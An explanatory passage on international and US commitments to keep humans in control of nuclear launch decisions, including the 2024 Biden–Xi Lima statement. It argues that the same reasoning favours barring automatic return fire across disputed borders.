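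Rival states have come closest to agreeing on human control in the case of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear review, committing to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. In December 2024 Congress added a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

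The Lima wording is narrow. It covers the decision but not the warning systems and advice that lead to it, so a president could keep full control and still act on a machine's false report. It also provides no means of verification. Even so, it is evidence that rivals can sometimes agree on such limits.

It is also evidence against the simple argument that decisions should be automated when time is short. A president may have only minutes to respond to a reported missile attack, and most commanders will never face a stronger case for automation. Governments have nevertheless promised to keep people in charge, because launching by mistake would be far worse than losing those minutes. The same reasoning could support a ban on automatic return fire across a disputed border. An army under such a ban might lose some drones and patrol robots if the other side really did attack, but its officers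 would have time to find out whether the first shots were a mistake.
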